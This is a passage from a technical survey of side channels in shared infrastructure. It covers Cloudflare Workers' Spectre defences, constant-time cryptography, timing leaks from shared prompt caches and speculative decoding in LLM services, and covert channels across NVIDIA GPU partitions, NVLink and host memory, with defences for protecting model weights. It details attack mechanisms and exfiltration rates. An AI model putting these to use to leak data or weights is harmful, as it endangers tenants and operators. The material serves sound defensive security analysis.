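Cloudflare Workers runs customers' scripts on servers close to their users, with thousands of customers in one process. V8 gives each script its own heap, the memory for its data, but until recently the hardware did not separate the heaps. A separate process for each customer would start more slowly and use more resources. Cloudflare froze the clock while a script computes, banned shared memory and extra threads, and in 2021 added a detector for Spectre attacks. Cloudflare's paper *Dynamic Process Isolation* said at the time that no complete defence against Spectre was known for any way of separating tenants, and that the company aimed to make attacks impractical.

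The detector monitors the processor's counts of events such as mispredicted branches, and moves suspicious scripts into separate processes. It was designed around an attack that leaked 120 bits an hour. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take more than two hours, but a script could use only 30 seconds of processor time.

*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeats the detector, which Schwarzl had helped design. The team ran the attack on Cloudflare's production servers against a victim script that they owned. It leaked up to 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy. At that rate, an attacker who knows where a 256-bit key is stored can read it in about 21 seconds. The team also used the attack to steal a login token.

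The attack got around each restriction separately.

- The script had no useful clock, so it asked another server for the time over a network connection. The team amplified each cache difference until the gap was about a millisecond, large enough to survive delays on the network.
- The attacker's script called the victim's, which usually made Cloudflare start the victim in the same process.
- A feature for long-lived connections reset the 30-second limit with every message, so one run could last more than 20 hours.
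- The detector isolated a script only after its run had ended, by which time the data was gone.
- The detector divided mispredictions by a measure of how much code the script was using. The constant network traffic raised that measure, and the attack looked like an ordinary busy script.

The attack ran fastest on quiet machines at night, with the clock on the same machine. Load slows it down, but an attacker can pick a data centre where it is night. Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that Cloudflare found no sign of real exploitation over the past three years, though the detector had missed the team's own attack.

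Cloudflare improved the detector so that it no longer waits for a script to finish. It also adopted the V8 sandbox, which replaces full memory addresses with offsets that can reach only 8 GB. The team confirmed that their attack code fails with the sandbox on, but V8 has not yet converted every kind of object, and other attack code might still work.

The third change uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels pages of memory and blocks any thread without the matching key. About 12 keys are available for customers' heaps. If Cloudflare assigns them at random, an attacker's heap and a victim's have different keys about 92% of the time, which stops the attack. Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* describes how to raise this to 100% in one common scenario. Cloudflare assigns the keys in rotation so that no two sandboxes within 32 GB share one, and an offset that reaches only 8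 GB therefore can't reach a heap with the same key. But if an attacker finds an object that still holds a full address, the attack would again succeed about one time in twelve.

Protection keys work only if the processor checks them before it transiently uses the data. Canella and colleagues bypassed them on an Intel chip in 2018, so operators who copy this design should confirm that their processors are not affected.

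Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that the software-only measures were insufficient and that hardware support is the most effective defence. Their evidence supports this for hostile code inside a shared process. But the servers already had this hardware, and Cloudflare deployed the keys with a software update in September 2025.

### Constant-time code

Fences and masks stop a program from reading secrets it should not have touched. A decryption program has to read its key, so it needs a different defence. Constant-time code follows three rules, which Cauligi and colleagues list:

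1. Secrets do not decide which way a branch goes.
2. Secrets do not decide which addresses the program reads or writes.
3. Secrets do not go into instructions whose duration depends on their inputs, such as division on many processors.

If a program compares a password with a guess and stops at the first wrong byte, its running time reveals how many bytes were right, so an attacker can find the password one byte at a time. A constant-time version compares every byte, collects the differences, and gives its answer at the end. The processor must also execute each instruction in a time that doesn't depend on the secret data, and Intel has a mode that guarantees this for a list of instructions.

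These rules do not protect against Spectre. The bounds check at the start of this section satisfies all three if the array holds only public data, but it can still leak a key from elsewhere in memory. According to Mosier and colleagues, LLVM's load hardening does not fully solve this because it protects data that a program should never load, but a cryptographic program loads its secrets on purpose.

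Serberus, a defence built into a modified version of LLVM, tracks where secrets could transiently end up and blocks the paths by which they could leak. It comes with a proof that covers Spectre v1, v2, v4 and attacks on returns, for processors that match the paper's model. Serberus needs a processor with several recent Intel features, and the program has to follow slightly stricter rules than ordinary constant-time code. It slowed cryptographic routines by 21.3% on average, compared with 24.9% for the best existing combination of defences, which protects less. On large blocks of data, the average slowdown was under 8%. Decrypting a weight file involves large blocks of data, so the lower figure is more relevant to a model server.

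### Two limits that programmers cannot see

Constant-time code assumes that the processor treats all data values alike. Two attacks showed that some processors do not.

*GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attacked a prefetcher in Apple's M-series chips. If a loaded value resembles a memory address, the prefetcher fetches whatever is stored there, even if the program never uses the value as an address. The attacker sends the victim inputs chosen so that an intermediate result looks like an address only if a guess about the key is right. A change in the cache then confirms the guess. The attack recovered keys from four cryptographic programs, including a 2,048-bit RSA key in under an hour.

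Apple told developers to turn on the chip's data-independent timing mode around sensitive code. The researchers found that this turns the prefetcher off on the M3 but not on the M1 or M2. On those older chips, a program has to disguise its intermediate values with random numbers or run on the slower cores, which lack the prefetcher. Intel's 13th-generation processors have a similar prefetcher that is harder to trigger, and Intel's constant-time mode disables it. Apple laptops are rare in clusters, but the next server processor may have a similar prefetcher, and software can turn it off only if the vendor provides a switch.

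Processors use slightly more power for some data values than for others. When a chip reaches its power or heat limit, it lowers its clock frequency, so a program can take more seconds to run the same number of cycles. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella et al., 2022) used this to steal keys over a network from two constant-time implementations of SIKE, an encryption scheme. The attacks took 36 and 89 hours.

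Intel and AMD did not plan microcode fixes and referred developers to guidance on writing code that hides the effect. Turning off frequency boost stops the attack in most cases but slows everything on the machine. Cloudflare and Microsoft instead changed their SIKE libraries to reject the inputs that made the attack possible, which slowed decryption by 5% and 11%. Mathematicians broke SIKE a few weeks later, so those fixes are no longer needed, but they show that software can block one way of exploiting the effect without removing the effect itself. The attack needed many hours of chosen inputs, so a program that decrypts a weight file once at start-up gives an attacker very little to measure.

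### Timing leaks that inference servers create

Inference servers also leak information through timing channels that their own software creates. These channels expose customers' prompts, and sometimes details of a model's architecture, but not its weights. They don't depend on the processor's design, so software can close them completely if the operator accepts the drawbacks.

**Shared prompt caches.** A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word. Many servers cache the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the reply starts sooner. If all customers share this cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and time the first word of the reply. A fast reply means somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

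Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested commercial services for shared prompt caches in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent prompts from one account, repeated them from another, and checked statistically whether the second account got faster replies. Seven providers, including OpenAI, shared cached prompts between customers, and several changed this after the researchers told them. The timings also suggested what type of architecture OpenAI's embedding model used, which OpenAI had not published.

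An attacker has to guess the text first, so a long, unpredictable prompt is fairly safe. A standard form with only one name or number unknown to the attacker is much more exposed, because the attacker can try the likely values.

The remedy is a separate cache for each tenant. The open-source server vLLM lets the operator attach a secret value to each request, and only requests with the same value share cached results. Separate caches reduce the number of requests a server can handle, by an amount that depends on how much text tenants have in common. Chu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss indirectly in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing*. Their system shares only text it classifies as harmless, and it handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as a server with a separate cache for every user. Separating every user is the worst case, and a cache for each company would lose less because colleagues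 often send similar prompts. The operator can instead delay every reply that uses the cache until it takes as long as one that doesn't. Customers then lose the faster reply, but the operator still saves the computation.

In **speculative decoding**, a small, fast model proposes the next few tokens (words or pieces of words), and the large model checks them all in one step. This is unrelated to speculative execution in processors. If the guesses are good, several tokens arrive at once, and otherwise only one does. The number that arrive at each step depends on the text, and an observer on the network can see this pattern in the sizes of encrypted packets.

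In *Privacy Risks of Speculative Decoding*, Wei and colleagues (2024) recorded these patterns for 50 known prompts and then tried to identify which one a user had sent. They were right between about 78% and 100% of the time across four decoding methods when the replies had little randomness, compared with 2% for random guessing. With more randomness, the accuracy for one method fell to 24%. Picking one prompt out of 50 is much easier than reading an unknown conversation, but the attack could still tell an observer which of a few sensitive questions someone asked.

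The server can pad every packet to the same size. Suppose a speculative decoding step produces up to five tokens and 2.5 on average, at four bytes each. Padding then increases the text payload of a 1,000-token reply from 4 KB to 8 KB, which hardly matters. But an observer can still count the packets, and text that is easy to predict needs fewer of them. To hide the packet count, the server can send one token per step at a steady pace. The user then gets the reply no faster than without speculative decoding, although the GPU still finishes early and can start on the next request.

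## Sharing one GPU among tenants

A small job rarely uses all of a large GPU, so operators let several tenants use the same chip. NVIDIA offers four ways to do this. Each separates different parts of the GPU, and tenants can observe each other through the parts they still share.

### What each sharing mode separates

**Time-slicing** is the default. A scheduler inside the GPU runs one program for a short turn, then switches to the next. Each program has its own page tables, but all programs use the same compute units, L2 cache and TLBs.

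**Multi-Process Service (MPS)** lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time. It limits how much of the GPU each program can use, but doesn't tie a program to particular compute units or memory banks. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, advise against using it between tenants who distrust each other, partly because an error in one program can affect the others. MPS is better suited to running several jobs from one team.

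**Virtual GPUs (vGPU)** give each virtual machine a fixed part of the GPU's memory and its own copy of the driver. The virtual machines take turns on the compute units, and each turn lasts milliseconds. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang) reports that Microsoft Azure offered its A10 vGPU machines in five regions in 2022 and 48 by 2025.

The default vGPU schedule, called best effort, lets the virtual machines compete for time. The length of a turn varies with the neighbours' load, so a tenant can tell how busy its neighbours are by timing the gaps in its own work. Jin and colleagues saw this variation on both Azure and Vultr. Under the other two schedules, equal share and fixed share, turns were almost constant in length. An operator can therefore close this leak by changing the schedule, though a neighbour's unused time may then go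 to waste.

**MIG** is available on NVIDIA's server GPUs from the Ampere generation (2020) on. It divides a GPU into up to seven instances, which run at the same time on separate parts of the hardware.

| Mode | Compute units | GPU memory | L2 cache | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Used in turns | One pool, separate page tables | Common | Common |
| MPS | Used at once, with limits | One pool, with limits | Common | Common |
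| vGPU | Used in turns | A fixed part each | Common | One per virtual machine, with a common manager on the host |
| MIG | Separate | A fixed part each | Separate slices | Common, if the tenants are in containers |

In all four modes, the tenants also share the GPU's link to the host. Some servers can combine vGPU with MIG, which gives each tenant separate hardware and a separate driver.

### Why GPUs leak mostly through contention

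A GPU mostly switches to another thread where a CPU would speculate. In 2018, NVIDIA said it believed its GPU hardware was immune to Spectre and Meltdown, and it updated only its drivers, which run on the host CPU. None of the GPU attacks below use transient execution.

There is less evidence for GPUs than for CPUs because NVIDIA publishes little about how its chips work internally. Zhang and colleagues had to work out the structure of the TLBs by experiment, and their results contradicted several earlier findings. A speculative-execution flaw could exist in a part that nobody outside NVIDIA has examined.

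Contention is a much simpler source of leaks. It needs only a component that both tenants use and that slows down for one when the other uses it. The attacker can also run thousands of threads at once, which helps fill a shared structure and average out measurement noise. MIG has removed the most obvious of these leaks by dividing the caches and memory between tenants, so recent attacks target smaller components that tenants still share.

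Some accelerators sit inside a CPU core, where the usual reasoning about GPUs doesn't apply. Recent Intel Xeon processors have a matrix unit called AMX, which the chip powers down when it is idle. The next matrix multiplication takes longer because the unit has to power up again. Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, used this delay to detect whether a model had recently used the unit. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of its specialised parts, they identified the chosen expert with 100% accuracy. In another test, they could tell with 81% accuracy whether a particular example had been in a model's training data, but neither test recovered weights.

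They also report that the wake-up delay can replace the cache as the channel for leaking memory, which would get around defences that protect only the cache. Linux lets a program use AMX only after the program requests permission, so an operator can close this leak in software by keeping sensitive models off the unit, though those models will run more slowly. Keeping the unit awake would also hide the delay but would use more power. Intel would probably have to change the chip to keep both the speed and the power saving.

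### Memory that nobody cleared

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes a leak that an attacker can exploit without measuring timing. Each compute unit has a small, fast local memory, and some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear it between programs. An attacker's program could read data the previous program had left there. The researchers did not find the leak on NVIDIA's GPUs.

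On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, an attacker could collect about 5.5 MB of data each time the victim used the GPU, or about 181 MB for each question the victim sent to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers reconstructed the model's replies from this data. They needed to know which model the victim was using because they had to run the captured values through its final layer, whose weights were public.

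The demonstration recovered replies, not weights. But programs that multiply matrices often copy pieces of the weights into local memory, so some of those could be left behind too. An operator with weights on an affected GPU should treat this leak as more serious than any of the timing attacks below.

The leak of data left in a GPU's local memory is the easiest to close, because the driver can clear that memory between programs. AMD announced a driver mode that does this and also stops programs from running side by side, but an administrator has to turn it on. A program can instead clear its own local memory before it finishes, but the compiler may remove that step because it has no effect on the program's results.

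### Virtual machines that take turns

Under vGPU, two virtual machines never run on the compute units at the same time, so the attacker needs a hardware component that retains traces of the victim's activity from one turn to the next. Jin and colleagues considered caches and translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). A program can replace most of a data cache in one turn, which destroys the trace. A TLB entry covers much more memory than a cache line, so the TLB's contents survive better.

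The attack applies Prime+Probe, the technique from the first section, to the last-level TLB. It shows which parts of the TLB the victim used during its turn, and how heavily.

NVIDIA's software made this difficult. Programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, normally get memory in 2 MB pages. Filling the A10's last-level TLB with pages of that size would take 64 GB, but a virtual machine usually gets between 4 and 12 GB of the A10's memory. The researchers found that Vulkan, a graphics interface, allocates 64 KB pages and that CUDA keeps this size when it imports them, which reduces the memory needed to fill the TLB to 2 GB.

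The attack identified, with up to 91% accuracy, which websites a virtual desktop's user visited. In a second test, it revealed hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2. These tests show that traces cross between virtual machines, but neither involved a machine-learning job, so they provide little evidence of what the traces would reveal about a model.

NVIDIA decided that the behaviour was not a bug and lifted its embargo in March 2025. It also told the researchers that newer GPU designs would isolate the TLB better.

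Software could close this leak on existing GPUs if the vGPU manager cleared the TLB at the end of every turn. Jin and colleagues say this would eliminate the attack completely. Only NVIDIA can add this, because the vGPU software is closed-source. Every program would then have to rebuild its translations each turn, and the researchers think the slowdown might be too large for production use. They don't give a measurement, and the slowdown may be tolerable for an operator who can lengthen the turns.

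A tenant cannot clear the TLB, but it can make the traces harder to read by accessing random addresses during sensitive work. It can also watch for unusually frequent TLB misses and move to another server if they appear.

### The last-level TLB under MIG

The TLB is a harder problem under MIG. Zhang and colleagues found that on NVIDIA's A30 and A100 GPUs, all MIG instances share one last-level TLB, although NVIDIA had described the whole memory system as divided. Because the instances run at the same time, the TLB can't be cleared between turns.

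A sender and receiver can use the two halves of the GPU's last-level translation lookaside buffer (TLB) as a covert channel. The sender reads 11 pages whose translations go to the first half to send a 0, or to the second half to send a 1. This pushes the receiver's translations out of that half, so the receiver's next read takes over 1,250 clock cycles instead of under 850.

On an A30 in the laboratory, the channel carried 31.47 kbit/s with 0.21% of bits wrong, and 18 kbit/s with no errors. The researchers then rented parts of an A100 from a commercial provider, Puzl Cloud, and got three of their own accounts onto the same GPU. The speed there was almost the same, but it fell to about 25 kbit/s while the sender's instance was also training an image model.

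Ordinary programs rarely reach the last-level TLB, because the level above it covers up to 64 GB of memory and no MIG instance on these GPUs has more than 40 GB. The channel therefore has little noise, and a victim leaks little through it by accident. In a preliminary test, the researchers still identified with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using.

A complete fix would divide the TLB between instances, which requires new hardware. As a stopgap, the researchers wrote a program that runs in an otherwise empty MIG instance, watches for suspicious TLB activity and floods the TLB with noise when it finds some. It stopped the channel without slowing the other tenants, but it takes up an instance and some power. It also depends on a detection threshold, so a sender might avoid detection by transmitting slowly.

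Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket but had told them nothing further by the time they published. NVIDIA has since said that its next GPU generation, Hopper, mitigates the TLB side channel.

### Video units and the link to the host

*Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, examines parts of the GPU outside the compute units. Most of its attacks work only under MPS. An unprivileged program can use NVIDIA's monitoring library to read how busy the video and JPEG units are, or how fast the memory clock is running. Covert channels based on these readings carry only 0.5 to 2 bits per second.

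A GPU's video decoder and JPEG unit can both act as side channels. The decoder's activity showed which of 40 websites a user was visiting, with 89% accuracy. On an A100, the JPEG unit's activity gave clues about which image model a neighbour was training, because a model with more layers takes longer to process each batch, so the unit decodes new images less often.

MIG gives each instance its own media units, but all instances share the same PCIe link to the host. The time one instance took to copy data from the host grew roughly in line with the number of other instances doing the same. Miao and colleagues used this slowdown to build a 6.8 kbit/s covert channel between MIG instances on an A100, with 3.3% of bits wrong.

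The link can also reveal which model a neighbour is running, if the model is too large for its instance. Some serving software keeps part of the weights in host memory and copies each layer in when it is needed. The pattern of this traffic depends on the model. The attacker checked the traffic every 20 milliseconds and could tell 12 language models apart with 93.75% accuracy. The attacker learned which model was running but not its weights, even though the weights were crossing the link.

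An operator can prevent this identification by choosing an instance large enough to hold the whole model, because the link then carries little traffic once the model has loaded. Blocking tenants from the monitoring library would make the traffic harder to observe, but a tenant can still infer it by timing its own copies.

The covert channel is harder to close. Miao and colleagues suggest giving each instance a fixed share of the link, which wastes bandwidth whenever an instance is idle. They also mention shaping the traffic so that it no longer follows the workload, but leave this to future work. If a driver could shape the traffic precisely enough, new hardware might not be necessary. NVIDIA acknowledged receipt of their report in February 2024.

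### Memory barriers that cross the L2 cache

The second generation of MIG arrived in 2022 with the H100, the first Hopper GPU. NVIDIA designed it to support confidential computing, so its isolation has to withstand more determined attackers. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues tested whether the divided L2 cache keeps tenants apart.

Splitting the GPU into instances does stop ordinary cache attacks. Reads and writes in one instance never pushed another instance's data out of the cache. The one exception found is that the GPU empties every instance's L2 cache when any program on the GPU ends, but that happens too rarely to be of much use to an attacker.

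The leak comes from memory barriers, which are instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. On the H100, a barrier in one instance also causes activity in the L2 slices of the others. Programs seldom use these barriers directly, but the GPU issues them whenever a program launches a kernel. Language models launch many kernels, and one run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, launched about 19,000.

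The barriers slow a particular kind of read by about 0.7%, and the attacker detects them by timing that read. Noise would usually hide so small a difference, but this read's timing is unusually steady, and the attacker averages it over thousands of threads. The resulting covert channel carried up to 1.57 kbit/s, and between 0.77 and 1.30 kbit/s when one or two other tenants were also launching kernels.

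The timing of the launches depends on the model's design. Gu and colleagues recorded three-second traces of 20 language models and trained a classifier that identified the model about 94% of the time. They could also estimate the length of a reply. The model uses long kernels for the prompt and short ones for the reply, so an attacker can measure how long the reply took. For GPT-Neo replies of 30 to 100 tokens, they found the exact number of tokens in 97.4% of cases.

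These results depend on the victim handling one request at a time. If the server processes several together, the attacker can see the set of reply lengths but can't tell which length belongs to which request. Busy servers normally group requests for efficiency, which also gives them some protection. The researchers argue that MIG users often have too little traffic to group requests.

The victim can also weaken the leak by renting a second instance and issuing random barriers there, but this is expensive. Another option is to combine its work into fewer, longer kernels, which takes a lot of engineering, especially if the program relies on closed libraries with many short kernels. Both methods make the signal harder to read but don't close the channel. Preventing barriers in one instance from affecting another would probably require new hardware, since the leak appeared with every driver version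 tested.

On the older A30 and A100, explicit barriers also affect other instances, but launching a kernel doesn't issue one, so the side-channel attack on language models fails. Hopper mitigated the TLB leak but made every kernel launch visible to other instances, so an operator can't assume that a newer GPU leaks less in every respect.

NVIDIA received the report in June 2025 and lifted its embargo that October. It gave the researchers no details of any fix for Hopper, but said that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate MIG instances better, which weakens the signal. The researchers could not test AMD's MI300X, which can also be partitioned. AMD planned to remind customers of existing advice on side channels.

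### PAGE404: shared counters and a shared driver

NVIDIA's GH200 joins an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, which helps when a model's working data doesn't fit in GPU memory. To speed up repeated reads, the GPU counts how often it reads each region of CPU memory. After 256 reads, it notifies the driver, which moves the page into GPU memory.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found two separate leaks in this mechanism. Both cross MIG instances.

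The GPU has only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and all MIG instances share them. When a set is full, a new region takes over an existing counter and the old count is lost. A sender and a receiver in different instances can use this to communicate.

1. The receiver reads a page of CPU memory almost 256 times.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough other regions to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
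3. The receiver makes the last few reads. If the page moves to GPU memory, its count survived and the bit is 0. If the page stays where it is, the bit is 1.

This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% of bits wrong. Using two sets of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%. The researchers used a modified driver to study the counters, but the attack needs no special privileges.

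The counters can also reveal what a victim is running, but only if the victim's GPU program reads CPU memory in this way. The researchers had to change their test programs to do this, and could then tell ten of them apart with about 94% accuracy. The attack would reveal little about an ordinary model whose weights fit in GPU memory.

Tenants in containers share one driver on the host, which migrates pages in several steps, one after another. If a neighbour is launching kernels or allocating memory, the attacker's migration has to wait. The attacker measures the delay by counting how many more times it can read the page before the page moves, normally 20 to 30.

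As a covert channel, this carried 8,100 bits per second with 4% of bits wrong, but worked in only about half of all runs. It is the better side channel because every GPU program has to use the driver.

- The attacker identified which of 20 language models a neighbour was running with up to 94% accuracy.
- A classifier trained on one provider's GH200 still identified the model 72% of the time on another provider's machine, which had different driver and CUDA versions.
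- For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the attacker estimated the number of tokens processed to within 4.6 on average. This test used only 20 prompts, one at a time.
- The attacker could tell apart 25 programs that ran only on the CPU, with up to 89% accuracy.

The last result is surprising, and the paper doesn't fully explain it. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute it to a lock on a process's memory map, which the driver needs for a migration. But they describe threads of the same process competing for that lock, whereas the attacker and victim are different processes. The measurements suggest a leak, but an operator would have to find its real cause before fixing it.

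The two leaks also need different fixes. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose dividing the counters between MIG instances, which requires a new chip, and isolating the driver's performance for each tenant, which is a software change. A separate driver for each tenant, as vGPU provides, might achieve this isolation, but NVIDIA doesn't offer vGPU on Arm systems like the GH200. Even with separate drivers, the tenants would still share the manager on the host, and nobody has tested whether the delays would move there.

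If an operator's models fit in GPU memory, there may be an easier remedy that the paper doesn't discuss: the driver could ignore the GPU's notifications. Pages move only because the driver acts on them, so the attacker would have no migrations to observe. That should close the counter leak without a new chip. However, all tenants would still share the driver, so an attacker might find another request to time.

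### NVIDIA's reply to PAGE404

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it did not consider them a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the fast link between the CPU and GPU in a GH200.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack does not require the attacker and the victim to share the physical link. They added that on systems with several GH200s, tenants can still delay each other through the driver.

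They are right about NVLink, because the attacks rely on counters and a driver, and the researchers found that delays in the driver's software far outweighed any on the link. NVIDIA's other reason is stronger. The side channels reveal which model is running and roughly how much text it handles, and the researchers call their results mainly coarse. They describe how a future attack might count a victim's memory reads to within 5%, but that would still be far from reading a model weight.

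The sender in a covert channel chooses what to transmit, so it can send exact data, and the argument that the leak is coarse does not apply. At 8,500 bits per second, the channel is also fast enough to matter. NVIDIA's position is reasonable for a customer who worries only about curious neighbours, but much less reassuring for one who has cut a job off from the network and needs to be sure that malicious code inside it cannot send anything out.

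### What these attacks can take

None of these studies recovered a model's weights by observing another tenant. *LeftoverLocals* recovered the text of replies, and *GATEBLEED* recovered a model's choice of expert and facts about its training data. The attacks across MIG revealed which model or framework was running, and in two cases the length of the text. The vGPU attack revealed websites and positions in a game.

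An operator who worries only about observation can therefore accept a MIG neighbour if the model's identity and the amount of traffic are not secret. An attacker may gain nothing from identifying a public model. To identify an unreleased one, the attacker would first need to train a classifier on traces of it, which are difficult to collect without access to the model.

The answer changes if malicious code might be running inside the job. The next table shows how long each channel across MIG would take to send two assets from the threat model: the 50 MB adapter and the 63 GB reduced copy of a 1 TB model. The times don't account for transmission errors.

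| Channel across MIG | Tested on | Best reported speed | 50 MB adapter | 63 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | A30, A100 | 31.47 kbit/s | 3.5 hours | 6 months |
| Page-migration counters | GH200 | 15.5 kbit/s | 7 hours | 1 year |
| Driver delays | GH200 | 8.1 kbit/s | 14 hours | 2 years |
| PCIe link | A100 | 6.8 kbit/s | 16 hours | 2.3 years |
| Memory barriers | H100 | 1.57 kbit/s | 3 days | 10 years |

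A receiver has to stay on the same GPU as the sender for all of that time, which is realistic for the adapter because many jobs run for days. A single channel is too slow to send the weights of a large model, but a 1 TB model would need many GPUs, and each one shared with an attacker adds another channel. Small models are more exposed, and they are also the most likely to run on a slice of a GPU. A model with 1 billion parameters takes up about 500 MB at 4 bits per weight, which the TLB channel could send in a day and a half.

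Software cannot reliably close most of these channels on the GPUs that operators already own. NVIDIA has improved isolation mainly by changing later chips, but a new chip can also add new shared components, as the GH200 did. If an operator can't rule out malicious code inside a job that holds secret weights, the job should not share its GPU with another tenant, because MIG is not enough to contain that code.

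## Giving each tenant whole GPUs

Giving each tenant whole GPUs closes most of the channels that cross MIG partitions, because the tenants no longer share a TLB, an L2 cache or page-migration counters. But the GPUs still sit in one server, where they share data links and host memory.

| Part of the server | When two tenants share it | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink and its switches | Their GPUs can reach each other over NVLink | Divide the network, or give all of it to one tenant |
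| PCIe | Their GPUs connect through the same PCIe switch | Choose GPUs behind different switches |
| Network card | One card serves both | Give each tenant a card |
| Host memory | Both use memory attached to the same CPU | Put each tenant on a different CPU |
| L3 cache | Both run on the same CPU | Page colouring, or different CPUs |
| GPU driver | Both run in containers on one host | Give each tenant a virtual machine |
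| Power and cooling | Always, within one server | Use separate servers |

Power could in principle work as a channel even without a probe. If all the GPUs in a server share one power limit, a heavy job may force a neighbour's GPU to slow down, and the neighbour can detect the slowdown by timing its own work. None of the attacks below uses this channel.

### Probing one GPU's cache from another

In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server in which NVLink connects eight P100 GPUs. A program on one of these GPUs can allocate memory on another and read it over NVLink. The team found that, of the two GPUs' L2 caches, only the one on the GPU that holds the memory stores the data. This saves the hardware from keeping several copies consistent, but it lets a program on one GPU fill another GPU's cache and time its accesses to it.

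The attacker's program runs on GPU 1, allocates memory on GPU 0, where the victim is running, and uses Prime+Probe on GPU 0's L2 cache over the link. The attacker needs no administrator rights and never runs a program on the victim's GPU. Using a separate GPU also helps the attacker, because the program can store its measurements there without adding noise to the cache it is monitoring.

The team used this method to identify which program a neighbour was running and, in a simple demonstration, the number of neurons in one hidden layer of a neural network. That reveals part of the architecture, which is hard to keep secret anyway. The covert channel is much more serious. It carried 3.95 MB per second, about a thousand times the speed of the TLB channel across MIG, with an error rate of 1.3%. At that rate, a malicious program inside the victim's job could send out the 63 GB copy of a 1 TB model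 in under four and a half hours.

The attack works only if the attacker's program can allocate memory on the victim's GPU. On some shared servers, every job can access every GPU. The scheduler assigns each job a GPU but doesn't enforce the assignment, so a malicious job can use the others. If each tenant's container or virtual machine exposes only that tenant's GPUs, the attacker should have no way to allocate memory on the victim's. An operator can close this channel by configuring the server this way, and should test that the isolation works.

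*Spy in the GPU-box* argues that MIG would not stop the attack, because MIG divides a single GPU and the attacker uses a different GPU from the victim. The argument is plausible, but it could not be tested on the P100 or on the V100, where the team repeated its timing measurements, because neither supports MIG.

### Timing the traffic on NVLink

An attacker who cannot reach the victim's memory may still share a link with the victim. Suppose the attacker repeatedly sends 20 MB over a link that carries 20 GB per second. Each transfer takes 1 millisecond when the link is otherwise idle. If the victim starts sending too, and the link divides its capacity equally, the same transfer takes 2 milliseconds. By timing these transfers, the attacker can see when the victim communicates and for how long.

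A training job spread over several GPUs usually exchanges results after each batch, so the gaps between the slow periods show how long a batch takes. The slow periods last longer for larger models because the GPUs exchange more data. The values of the weights don't affect the transfer time, so this signal cannot reveal them.

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) used both this delay and the performance counters that report NVLink traffic. Its delay-based covert channel carried over 70 kbit/s with 4.78% of bits wrong. The paper also used the traffic as a side channel to tell ten deep-learning models apart.

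The researchers also found the leak between virtual machines on Google Cloud. They rented one machine with four V100 GPUs, split it into two virtual machines themselves, and identified which 3D character the neighbouring virtual machine was rendering with F1 scores above 88%. (An F1 score combines how many of the attacker's identifications are right with how many of the real cases the attacker finds.) They showed that a boundary between virtual machines does not hide contention on NVLink, but not that Google puts two customers on the same links.

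*NVBleed* tested the first two versions of NVLink, which connect GPUs directly, but not the switches that route traffic between GPUs in newer servers. A switch with enough capacity for every GPU at once might leave little contention to measure, but that would need testing.

### Host memory under separate GPUs

Two GPUs without NVLink between them can still interfere with each other in host memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a workstation and two servers. The leak occurs in the memory controller, the part of a CPU that handles every read and write to its attached memory.

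A GPU reads and writes host memory without the CPU copying each byte. An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates the addresses the GPU uses and confines it to the memory it may access. The IOMMU caches recent translations and looks up missing ones in page tables, which are also in host memory. On the workstation, the two GPUs had separate IOMMUs with separate caches, but all the page-table lookups went through the same memory controller.

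The attacker allocates a buffer in host memory, reads it repeatedly from its own GPU, and times the reads. When the victim's GPU writes to many pages of host memory, the IOMMU makes many lookups, and the attacker's reads slow down. At a steady 4 GB per second, writes spread over a large region delayed each read by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes that reused a small region caused no such delay. The signal disappeared when the researchers switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it back on. This is good evidence that the lookups cause the slowdown, although switching the IOMMU off may also change other aspects of how data reaches memory. The researchers could run this test only on the workstation, because they did not administer the other two machines.

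Reads in the opposite direction produced almost no signal. One model that kept some of its weights in host memory loaded them at about 8 GB per second and wrote intermediate results back at about 1 GB per second. Song and colleagues attribute the whole signal to the writes. This attacker can barely detect the copying of the weights, which an operator would worry about most.

### What the neighbour learns from host memory

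The attacker can tell when a model is generating text, and can use this to estimate roughly how long each reply is. On a two-socket server, Song and colleagues trained their estimator on one run of the victim and tested it on another. For five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the rank correlation between estimated and actual reply lengths was between 0.95 and 0.998, where 1 means the replies are in exactly the right order.

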